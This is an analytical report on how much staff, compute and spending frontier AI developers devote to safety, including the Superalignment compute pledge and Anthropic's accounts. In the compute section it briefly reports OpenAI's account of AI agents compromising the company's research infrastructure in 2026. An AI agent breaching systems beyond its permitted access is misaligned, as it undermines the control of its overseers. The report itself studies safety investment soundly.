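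Few developers have said how many people they have working on safety. Only three companies returned the survey for the summer 2025 edition. xAI reported three people who combined long-term research with tasks such as preventing jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions), and one more in product safety. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, said its number was confidential, and OpenAI wrote only that it had multiple teams.

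For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training is the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its main training run, and much of it has little to do with safety. For the July 2026 edition (2026), Z.ai reported more than ten people in a Safety Center devoted to immediate product safety. The second figure is probably lower because Z.ai left out the evaluation and post-training teams, not because it cut its safety staff.

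OpenAI and Anthropic named their safety teams in both of those editions but did not say how many people work on each. OpenAI's list grew from seven entries to eight when it added Preparedness. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and a "frontier red team", which tests its models for dangerous abilities. Meta named teams for alignment, preparedness and security in 2026. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank both times, although it answered many others in the 2026 survey.

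A company might withhold the number of its safety staff because a low number would attract criticism, or because a detailed breakdown could show rivals where it was investing. It is also tedious to classify staff who split their time between safety and product work. The lack of a published number is therefore weak evidence that a safety team is small.

The evidence on xAI is stronger because it comes from several sources. The company reported a safety team of only four people in 2025, and later press reports put the number at two or three. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and lowered the company from fourth to seventh place, partly because xAI had not returned that year's survey. Still, nothing in these reports suggests that the team grew after 2025, and four people would have been a tiny share of the staff at any company able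 to train frontier models.

### Olson's count of four developers

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of Olson's column, reports that she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson called her figures "a rough estimate".

Mentat says the counting method is undisclosed and the category of safety staff is undefined. The count could include all or only some of alignment researchers, testers who attack models to find weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff. A count of full-time safety staff also misses people who divide their time. Ten engineers who each spend half their week on safety amount to five full-time equivalents, but the count would include none of them.

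The total of 11,000 may be too low. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and Anthropic at least 2,300, which leaves some 4,200 for Google DeepMind and xAI together. But in 2025 Epoch AI had described DeepMind as much larger than OpenAI. Olson may have included only part of DeepMind or used older headcounts. Each additional 1,000 employees would lower the safety share by about 0.3 percentage points, so a fuller total could easily bring the share below 3 per cent.

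Mentat also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI. If the same tally includes them and the two or three people at xAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had about 170 between them. Anthropic's safety share could then have been at most about 7 per cent, and only if DeepMind had no safety staff. The four-company average is a poor guide to any one company, because it combines OpenAI's large department with xAI's very small one.

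Olson compared investment in safety roles with "the money going into making their systems more powerful", which is more a comparison of budgets than of staff numbers. Safety's share of spending could be well below its share of staff. If safety accounted for 3.4 per cent of the $2.9 billion Anthropic spent on everything except compute in 2025, it would have cost about $100 million, or 1 per cent of the company's total spending. The true figure would be higher if safety researchers earned more than the average employee, and including the compute they used would raise it further.

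Headcount is also a less complete measure of effort at these companies than at older ones. Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion, whereas Anthropic reached similar revenue with roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. Anthropic therefore has far more money and compute per employee, and AI agents increasingly do some of the research, so two safety teams of the same size could get very different amounts of work done.

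### Why another count found far fewer people

The 2025 count of the safety field lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and does not include xAI. The total of 85 is less than a quarter of Olson's 373. The count also lists ten governance staff at each of OpenAI and DeepMind, which brings the total to 105.

OpenAI accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap, with estimates of 15 and about 200. The estimates for Anthropic and DeepMind together are proportionally much closer, at 70 and roughly 170.

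The field count is what its compiler called an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and each organisation's research output. For the large developers, he included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, relying partly on their published research agendas. When a reader was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind, he replied that he might have underestimated them because both companies had grown so quickly, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

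This method works best for researchers who publish. It probably misses people who test models for dangerous capabilities before a release, build classifiers or monitor what models do inside the company. Some of this work is narrow safety work by any reasonable definition. The estimate for OpenAI looks especially low, since 15 people would be only about two for each of the seven topics the company listed in its December 2025 survey answer.

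Growth explains only a small part of the gap between the two counts, which were six months apart. Technical safety staff across the field had been increasing by about 21 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent in six months. Even if the three developers' safety teams had grown as fast as Anthropic's whole workforce did in 2025, the 85 people would have become about 133. Most of the remaining difference must come from definitions and methods.

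The two counts give rough limits for the share of staff doing narrow safety work. Eighty-five people would be 0.8 per cent of 11,000 employees, and 373 people would be 3.4 per cent. The true share probably lies between them, because the field count seems to have missed some researchers and Olson's count probably includes staff who do other kinds of safety work. With a range that wide, even a doubling of the share from one year to the next could go undetected.

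The field count is more useful for measuring growth because its compiler also made an estimate in 2022. He put technical safety staff at about 300 that year and about 600 in 2025. OpenAI's total workforce grew much faster, roughly twelvefold between February 2023 and March 2026. But only about one in seven of the technical researchers in the 2025 count worked at a frontier developer. The rest were at universities, non-profits, government institutes and smaller companies. Safety teams at the frontier developers could therefore have grown quickly even though the field as a whole did not, and the compiler found those teams the hardest to measure.

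Other readers pointed out that the count covers people at recognised safety organisations but leaves out many academics who do similar work under another name. The same problem arises inside companies, where a researcher who makes a model's reasoning easier to check may belong to a team with "safety" in its name at one developer and to a general research team at another.

### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

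Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and that about 16 remained that August. The departures followed the May resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo said the exits were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

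These two numbers are more comparable with each other than any other pair for a frontier developer, because they share a source and a definition. By these figures, 47 per cent of the group left within about eight months. If OpenAI hired no replacements, its AGI safety share fell from about 3.9 per cent of staff to 2.1 per cent, or less given that the company was growing at the same time.

But Kokotajlo was tracking a particular group of people, so his count could only fall, and the 16 would exclude anyone OpenAI recruited for similar work in 2024. He had also left four months earlier and was relying on what he knew from outside. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not address the number. Goldman also reported that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, and that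 other employees worked on the safety of current models.

Without turnover figures for OpenAI's other departments, we cannot tell whether safety staff left at an unusual rate. But the loss of so many experienced people matters more than the headcount suggests, because new recruits need time to build up the same knowledge. A year later, in its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute still urged OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

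Safety researchers who leave OpenAI may join another developer. Distrust of OpenAI's leadership may have helped Anthropic attract researchers, according to Lazzaro (2024). A move between the two companies leaves their combined safety staff unchanged, so adding up departures from each developer without counting arrivals would overstate the industry's losses.

More resignations followed in February 2026, when researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic left within the same week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. They included Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team. According to Intelligibberish, his parting letter described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. His account is evidence about the pressures on safety work at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that his team shrank, since the company could have replaced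 him.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic set off a public debate about safety. His announcement in September drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model's capabilities, so his departure very slightly raised the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety.

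### Teams that closed or moved

Reorganisations are harder to interpret than resignations, because the staff stay at the company. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. The team's task was to help ensure that the company's work benefited humanity, and Intelligibberish put its size at seven people. OpenAI moved them to other parts of the company. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", with the job of studying how the world will change in response to AI.

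The team's seven members were about 0.16 per cent of OpenAI's staff, so closing it made little difference to the safety share, whatever they did next. They also did not do safety work in the narrow sense, which is technical research on severe risks. The closure matters more for its possible effect on their influence. A separate team can have its own leader, budget and access to senior managers, and its members may lose all three when it closes, even if they continue the same work.

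OpenAI had earlier closed its AGI Readiness team, similarly explaining that the work would continue elsewhere. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim. A former team member might continue the same research under a new manager, spend half the week on product tasks, or stop safety work altogether, and in each case the company could truthfully say it had kept the person.

Reorganizing staff can distort a count of safety employees. Suppose a developer breaks up a safety team of 20 and moves its members to product groups, where each spends three quarters of the week on safety. The amount of safety work falls by a quarter, from 20 full-time equivalents to 15, but a count of people on dedicated safety teams falls to zero. A company that moved part-time contributors into a new safety department would seem to have invested heavily in safety, even if they worked the same number of hours on it as before.

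Safety staff inside a product group learn about new features early and can change them before release, but they answer to a manager whose main goal may be to release on time. Neither argument shows whether spending has risen, so the survey question about full-time equivalents would be more informative than a list of teams.

### What job advertisements add

Job advertisements are public, so outsiders can track them without a company's cooperation. Denain and Hutcheson examined openings in early March 2026 and found that sales and related roles had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. These roles made up 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, while research made up 12 and 7 per cent respectively.

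OpenAI's 21 openings related to custom chips made up 3 per cent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all. Because the 3 per cent is rounded, the true total could be anywhere from 600 to 840. If the total was 700, the company was advertising about 50 research jobs and nearly 200 in sales.

Much of the past year's growth in sales roles came from jobs for technical staff who help customers use AI. These jobs rose from 5 to 11 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 per cent at OpenAI. By then, OpenAI was advertising more than twice as many of these jobs as research jobs. Some of these employees may make customers' systems more reliable, but few would count as safety staff even under a broad definition.

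Denain and Hutcheson report no separate category for safety. Alignment and interpretability researchers would probably appear under research, so the figures of 12 and 7 per cent are rough upper limits on the share of openings in narrow safety research. Security engineers, moderators and policy staff would appear under other headings. Counting job titles that contain the word "safety" would include product safety managers and miss many interpretability researchers.

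According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. If it had 200 safety staff at the start, it would need about 156 more to keep their share of the workforce constant. If 7 per cent of the 3,500 additional employees were researchers, there would be 245 new researchers. Almost two thirds of them would have to work on safety, unless OpenAI also hired engineers and policy staff for safety work. OpenAI could hire that many safety staff, but nothing in the plan as reported gives safety such priority.

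This calculation treats openings as hires, but a company may also recruit senior researchers without advertising, acquire a team from another firm, or transfer people internally. An advertisement to replace someone who has left looks the same as one for an additional post.

Jobs that are hard to fill are overrepresented among the advertisements open on any given day. Suppose a company hires 12 salespeople and 12 safety researchers a year, at a steady pace. If a sales job takes one month to fill and a safety job takes three, an outsider will usually see one advertisement for sales and three for safety, so safety seems to be the higher priority even though the company hires equal numbers. A shortage of safety researchers would therefore inflate their share of advertisements while holding down their share of staff.

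Changes in openings also take time to affect the workforce. In another invented example, a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom work on safety, and only 3 per cent of its new hires are for safety roles. If it hires another 1,000 people and nobody leaves, it will have 80 safety staff among 2,000. The safety share will have fallen only from 5 to 4 per cent, even though the workforce has doubled. Openings can therefore give early warning of a decline, if the company fills them in the proportions it advertises.

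The March 2026 figures for research do not establish this kind of decline, because there are no matching figures from a year earlier. Research could have fallen as a share of openings while the number of research jobs increased, or its share could have held steady while the share for sales rose and the shares for administration and engineering fell. The advertisements also do not show whether safety researchers will become a smaller part of research.

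Job advertisements can also mislead when comparing developers, because developers staff similar work differently. Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind advertises few sales jobs, and any safety openings would make up a larger share of its list. xAI had 27 openings for staff who prepare and label training data, almost seven times the four safety staff it had reported in mid-2025. Other developers often give this work to contractors, so these openings would lower the safety share of xAI's advertised jobs relative to its rivals'.

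## Compute set aside for safety

OpenAI is the only frontier developer known to have promised safety research a specific share of its compute, pledging 20 per cent in July 2023. People who worked on or closely with the team at the centre of the effort later said the team received 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI disputes parts of their account but is not known to have given its own figure, and no figure is known for any other developer.

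The share of compute that goes to safety can differ greatly from the share of staff who work on it, and even a large safety team can do little if other teams get priority access to the chips.

### The July 2023 pledge

The pledge appeared on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and co-founder. They warned that AI systems much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and that OpenAI had no way to control them. Existing alignment methods relied on people to judge what a model does, which people could not do reliably for a system far more capable than themselves. Leike and Sutskever set up a team called Superalignment to solve the problem within four years.

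The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. It first had to find a way to train such a system on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help judge the results. It would then search the system for problematic behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. Every step needs compute, and in the final stage AI systems would largely replace human researchers. A shortage of compute would therefore hurt this plan more than it would hurt most research programmes.

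OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would put a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" into working out how to align superintelligent systems. It linked the compute to the work of a new team, which it called its main bet in basic research, and added that "we expect many teams to contribute". It described the new team's work as an addition to what it already did to make products such as ChatGPT safe.

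Some people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would use a fifth of the company's computing power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes a post by Leike that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which left out the words "secured to date".

### What the team received

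OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews. According to these sources, senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

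The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. But one source said the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without the only person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage existed from the start. If that is right, the board dispute cannot explain it, and OpenAI probably never planned to deliver much of the compute in the first year.

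Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other parts of the company.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that the team had received less compute than promised (the blogger Zvi reproduced the main passages in *OpenAI #16*). Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had "the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying that the commitment had never been realistic. Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that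 the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

The team's poor hardware may make the shortfall larger than it appears from the percentage. For example, if the team's chips did a third as much work as the company's average chip, 1 to 2 per cent of the chips would provide only 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity. It is unclear whether the four people were counting chips or capacity.

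The team's share of compute was also smaller than its share of staff. Its 25 members were about 3 per cent of the 770 people OpenAI employed in 2023. Much of the company's compute served customers, so a fairer comparison counts only research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute budget on research in 2024, and by that proportion the team had 1.4 to 2.7 per cent of research compute. Its members therefore had less research compute per person than the average across all OpenAI employees, including lawyers and salespeople.

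The evidence for a large shortfall is fairly strong, although most of it comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have resented how OpenAI treated the team. Two publications reached similar conclusions almost two years apart, and Leike complained under his own name. But the two reports may share sources, so there could be as few as six witnesses rather than ten.

### OpenAI's account

In July 2024 members of the U.S. Senate asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to AI safety. The company replied that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". It also said it was still upholding the pledge, NDTV reported, and Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August. Neither he nor the company said how much compute safety work had used.

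The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI because it mentioned many teams. But OpenAI reserved the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligent systems, and treated the safety of current products as separate work. Under that wording, content moderation for ChatGPT would not count towards the 20 per cent, whichever team did it.

OpenAI has also worded the pledge differently. *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record by the policy-monitoring service ConductAtlas, quotes an OpenAI safety page that says the company has established a Superalignment team, "committing 20% of our compute to solving it". This wording ties the compute closely to the team and has no cut-off date. ConductAtlas recorded the text in May 2026 from an archived copy, so OpenAI may have written it before the team closed.

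OpenAI disputes another of the *New Yorker*'s claims, that it kept its better hardware for work that made money. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also defended a different approach to safety. They wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and stressed rigorous testing and tight feedback. A company that takes this view might move chips from long-range alignment research to tests of its next model. OpenAI's total safety compute could therefore have risen while Superalignment had too little, but the company has published nothing that would show whether this happened.

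A later exchange suggests that research on the most severe risks lost status at OpenAI. When the *New Yorker* asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. Altman said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative's remark is weak evidence about budgets, though, and OpenAI still lists alignment among its research teams.

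No known court testimony covers the team's share of compute either. Altman and Brockman both testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused them of abandoning OpenAI's founding purpose to make money. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was not about how OpenAI divided its chips, so the verdict is not evidence for or against the reported 1 to 2 per cent.

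### What 20 per cent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The base for the percentage matters even more. The words "secured to date" suggest a base fixed in July 2023, and OpenAI's compute capacity has grown since then, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The table uses the 0.2 gigawatts as the base and gives safety's share of total capacity in brackets.

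| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of current compute | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.12 GW (20%) | 0.38 GW (20%) |
| 20 per cent of the 2023 base, every year | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.04 GW (6.7%) | 0.04 GW (2.1%) |
| 5 per cent of the 2023 base, every year | 0.01 GW (5%) | 0.01 GW (1.7%) | 0.01 GW (0.5%) |

With a fixed base, the promised compute does not grow with OpenAI's revenue, so its revenue elasticity is zero. A fifth of current compute would still have grown more slowly than revenue. It would have increased 9.5-fold in two years while OpenAI's revenue run rate increased about 13-fold, an elasticity of roughly 0.9.

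If only Superalignment's compute counted, the reported 1 to 2 per cent fell short of every row in the table. It was at most a tenth of the 20 per cent and two fifths of the 5 per cent. The reported figure is compatible only with a schedule that left most of the compute to the fourth year, and nobody can test that before the four years end in July 2027.

By then, keeping a pledge with a fixed base will take only a small share of a developer's compute. Five per cent of 0.2 gigawatts for four years is 0.04 gigawatt-years, which OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could supply in about eight days. A full fifth of the 2023 base for four years is 0.16 gigawatt-years, or about a month of that capacity. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so the real times would be shorter. OpenAI could therefore meet the 5 per cent version by giving alignment research 2 per cent of its end-2025 capacity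 for about a year. That would be of limited use to a team that had meant to finish its work within the four years.

These figures assume that "secured" compute means compute in operation, but the word can also cover chips that a company has ordered or reserved and not yet received. If OpenAI had already contracted by July 2023 for everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth of the base would be 0.12 gigawatts, or 6.3 per cent of its capacity at the end of 2025. That share is three times the figure in the table. If the company meant only the chips running that July, the base was probably below 0.2 gigawatts and the share lower than in the table.

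### Other developers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are not known to have made a comparable pledge or to have disclosed what share of their compute goes to safety. The most detailed outside estimates cover research compute as a whole, and some cover only total compute. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. Safety would have received $41 million to $82 million at the 1 to 2 per cent reported for Superalignment, or $820 million at 20 per cent, and no public information rules out either amount. At Google DeepMind, 1 per cent of compute was equivalent to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, so even a very small share could support a substantial research programme.

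A developer would have to decide which compute to count before publishing how much it uses for safety. Interpretability researchers usually study models that other teams have trained, and the developer could include or exclude the cost of that training. If a safety team spends $1 million on experiments with a model that cost $500 million to train, the developer could report either $1 million or $501 million.

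OpenAI has disclosed one example of how it uses chips for safety, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that its training jobs depended on. Until 6 August, most of the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its new Astra class of models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. The total was unusually small because OpenAI had paused much of the training that normally uses those chips.

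On 7 August OpenAI imposed stricter security rules on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Within a week Astra's chip allocation fell by a further 59 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI said that compute under new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Restricting a risky project therefore doesn't move its chips to safety research unless managers decide to put them there.

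### The running cost of safeguards

Filters have to run on every request, so the compute they use grows with sales, unlike the compute used for research. Anthropic has measured the compute used by its constitutional classifiers, which screen for dangerous content such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers are trained on examples generated from a "constitution", Anthropic's list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer while the main model is producing it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that this system added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

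A newer version, which Anthropic presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026, adds only about 1 per cent to compute because it checks exchanges in two stages. A very lightweight check screens every exchange, partly by reading internal signals the main model produces anyway, and sends only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. For example, if the first stage adds 0.5 per cent to every request and the second adds 25 per cent to one request in fifty, the average overhead is 1 per cent. The new system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

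If the original classifiers had screened all of Anthropic's $2.7 billion of inference in 2025, they would have cost about $520 million, or nearly 8 per cent of its total compute spending. The newer version would have cost about $27 million, or 0.4 per cent. Both amounts are upper limits, because Anthropic does not run these classifiers on all its models. But they show that a developer's safety share can fall steeply because its engineers found a cheaper way to provide the protection. Customers would have to use the models about 24 times as much for the cost to return to its old level.

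If OpenAI counts safety work across the whole company towards its pledge, the compute its safeguards use also affects how easily it could meet that pledge. About half of its compute went to inference in 2025. If, hypothetically, filters and monitors had increased its inference compute by 5 per cent, they would have used about 2.4 per cent of all its compute, which is more than a fifth of the 2023 base. OpenAI could then have met even the 20-per-cent-a-year version of the fixed pledge in 2025 without running any alignment experiments.

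### AI agents as a research input

Developers used to pay for most research labour through salaries, but they now pay for a growing part of it through compute, because AI agents write code, run experiments and track down faults for researchers. By mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay. The investor Tunguz, using OpenAI's data, put the figure at $14 in late March. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, put the median for October at $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 170 times the March level.

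The growth was fastest in research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's use grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department.

At $2,400 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year uses $600,000 of AI. Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 come to at least $1.2 million a year per employee, so agents may already cost about half as much as the people they assist. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from two companies, and OpenAI's costs are presumably below its list prices. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

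Spending on agents does not measure the value of their work. In October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. They completed only 46 per cent of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and the improvement may be partly due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' judgement. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

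A staff count doesn't show how much each team uses AI agents. In a hypothetical research department of 1,000 people, 50 work on safety. If everyone uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, safety accounts for 5 per cent of both staff and agent spending. If the safety researchers use only $600 worth each, they are still 5 per cent of staff but account for 1.3 per cent of agent spending. In that second case, if everyone's salary is $2,400 a day, safety accounts for 3.2 per cent of salaries and agent spending combined.

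Agents also make research compute harder to separate from inference. When a researcher asks an agent to write an experiment, the agent runs on a finished model, as it would for a customer. A developer could record that cost as research, inference or a general expense, and the choice would change safety's share of research compute.

### Whether safety researchers get the same

OpenAI's published median covers its whole research organisation, and the company has not published separate figures for its safety researchers. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day, over eleven times the median. Safety researchers could be among the heaviest or the lightest users without changing the median much. A commenter in the forum thread *Research acceleration* asked for the same data from safety groups, so that readers could compare how much agents speed up safety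 and capabilities work.

Safety researchers may well have equal access to agents. An agent that can debug a training run can also debug an interpretability experiment, and an extra user costs far less than a large training run. OpenAI has also stated an interest in using agents for safety research, writing in its September report that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is close to what its Superalignment team set out to build in 2023.

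Equal spending might still produce less progress in safety. Agents do best on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, such as making a program run faster. Much alignment research lacks such a goal because researchers are still working out how to tell whether a model is safe. Testing models for dangerous capabilities is easier to specify, so agents could speed up that part of narrow safety work more than the rest. OpenAI wrote that it could not assume progress in alignment and safety would keep pace.

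Researchers who use agents still need chips to run experiments. If agents let a researcher design five experiments in the time that one used to take, the researcher needs enough chips to run all five. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. A safety team with unlimited agents but a small allocation of chips would then sooner run into the same shortage that Leike described in 2024.

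## Company accounts and safety grants

No frontier developer is known to report safety as a separate cost in its accounts. In October 2026, Anthropic published detailed figures in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The figures imply that its research costs fell sharply relative to revenue, but safety's share of those costs could have grown or shrunk. The only safety spending for which developers regularly announce amounts is grants to outside researchers, which are tiny relative to current revenue.

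### Where safety costs sit

US companies usually sort their operating costs into four lines. Cost of revenue is the cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly inference. Research and development (R&D) covers researchers and the chips they use. The other two are sales and marketing, and general administration, which includes lawyers and finance staff.

Safety costs can fall under all four lines. An interpretability researcher's salary belongs in R&D, while the classifiers that screen customers' requests add to the cost of revenue. A specialist who deals with regulators probably counts as administration, and an engineer who explains a model's safeguards to a bank may count as sales. To publish a safety total, a developer would have to add up the safety costs in all four.

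US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total R&D expense, but not what the research was for. Starting with accounts for 2027, a new rule will make listed companies break each cost line down into items such as employee pay and depreciation. Readers will then see how much of a developer's R&D expense goes on pay, but not how much of that pay goes to alignment researchers. Companies can also leave out details too small to influence an investor, and a safety budget of 1 or 2 per cent of costs could easily be small enough to omit.

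### Anthropic's costs and revenue

Anthropic's main cost lines group spending by what was bought rather than by its purpose. The largest, compute and infrastructure, covers more than serving customers, so Sacra's *Anthropic* warns against using it to calculate the profit on each sale.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
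| Compute and infrastructure | about $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Personnel | about $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion | no figure |
| Other operating costs | about $0.4 billion | $4.9 billion | no figure |
| All operating costs | about $3.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue | about $2.00 | $0.55 | $0.58 |

The compute figure for the first half of 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The figure for a year earlier is calculated from ratios that Parekh took from the prospectus. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

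The table does not list research spending separately, but compute and personnel costs together give a rough ceiling for it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, or 89 per cent of that year's revenue of $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026, compute and personnel together came to 74 per cent of revenue. Even if all of that spending went to research, it was a smaller share of revenue than research compute alone was in 2025.

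The actual decline was probably much larger. If research made up 60 per cent of compute spending, as in 2025, it accounted for about $11.3 billion of the $18.8 billion that Sacra gives for the first nine months of 2026, or 34 per cent of revenue. The 2025 starting point is an estimate, but the accounts suggest it is not far off. Combining Sacra's figure for the first nine months of 2025 with the fourth-quarter ratio in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending that year at about $7.4 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $6.8 billion.

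On these figures, safety's share of research compute would have had to grow 2.6-fold for safety compute to keep pace with revenue. The accounts are consistent with that growth, and with a wide range of safety staff numbers. At Anthropic's average of about $1.2 million a year per employee, 100 safety staff would cost 0.4 per cent of revenue and 1,000 would cost 3.7 per cent. Either amount would fit within total personnel costs. Safeguards and policy work, which may fall outside research, further widen the range of possible safety spending.

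Anthropic's contracts for future compute are likely to lower the safety share of its total costs. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Sacra puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Some of that will appear in the accounts later, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

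Tully examined $630 billion in infrastructure contracts and calculated that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of them by value. If sales disappointed, managers could cut research salaries much faster than payments for chips, which would put safety jobs at risk. But unsold capacity would leave chips idle, and safety researchers could use them at little extra cost.

### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

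The prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its amendments are not known to disclose a safety budget or the number of safety staff. The cover describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form lets directors spend more on safety than would maximise profit, but it sets no minimum.

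Who controls the company therefore matters more. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect a majority of the board, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements make Anthropic less like the firm in the economic models, which counts only its own losses, but they don't show whether it spends more on safety, or how much more.

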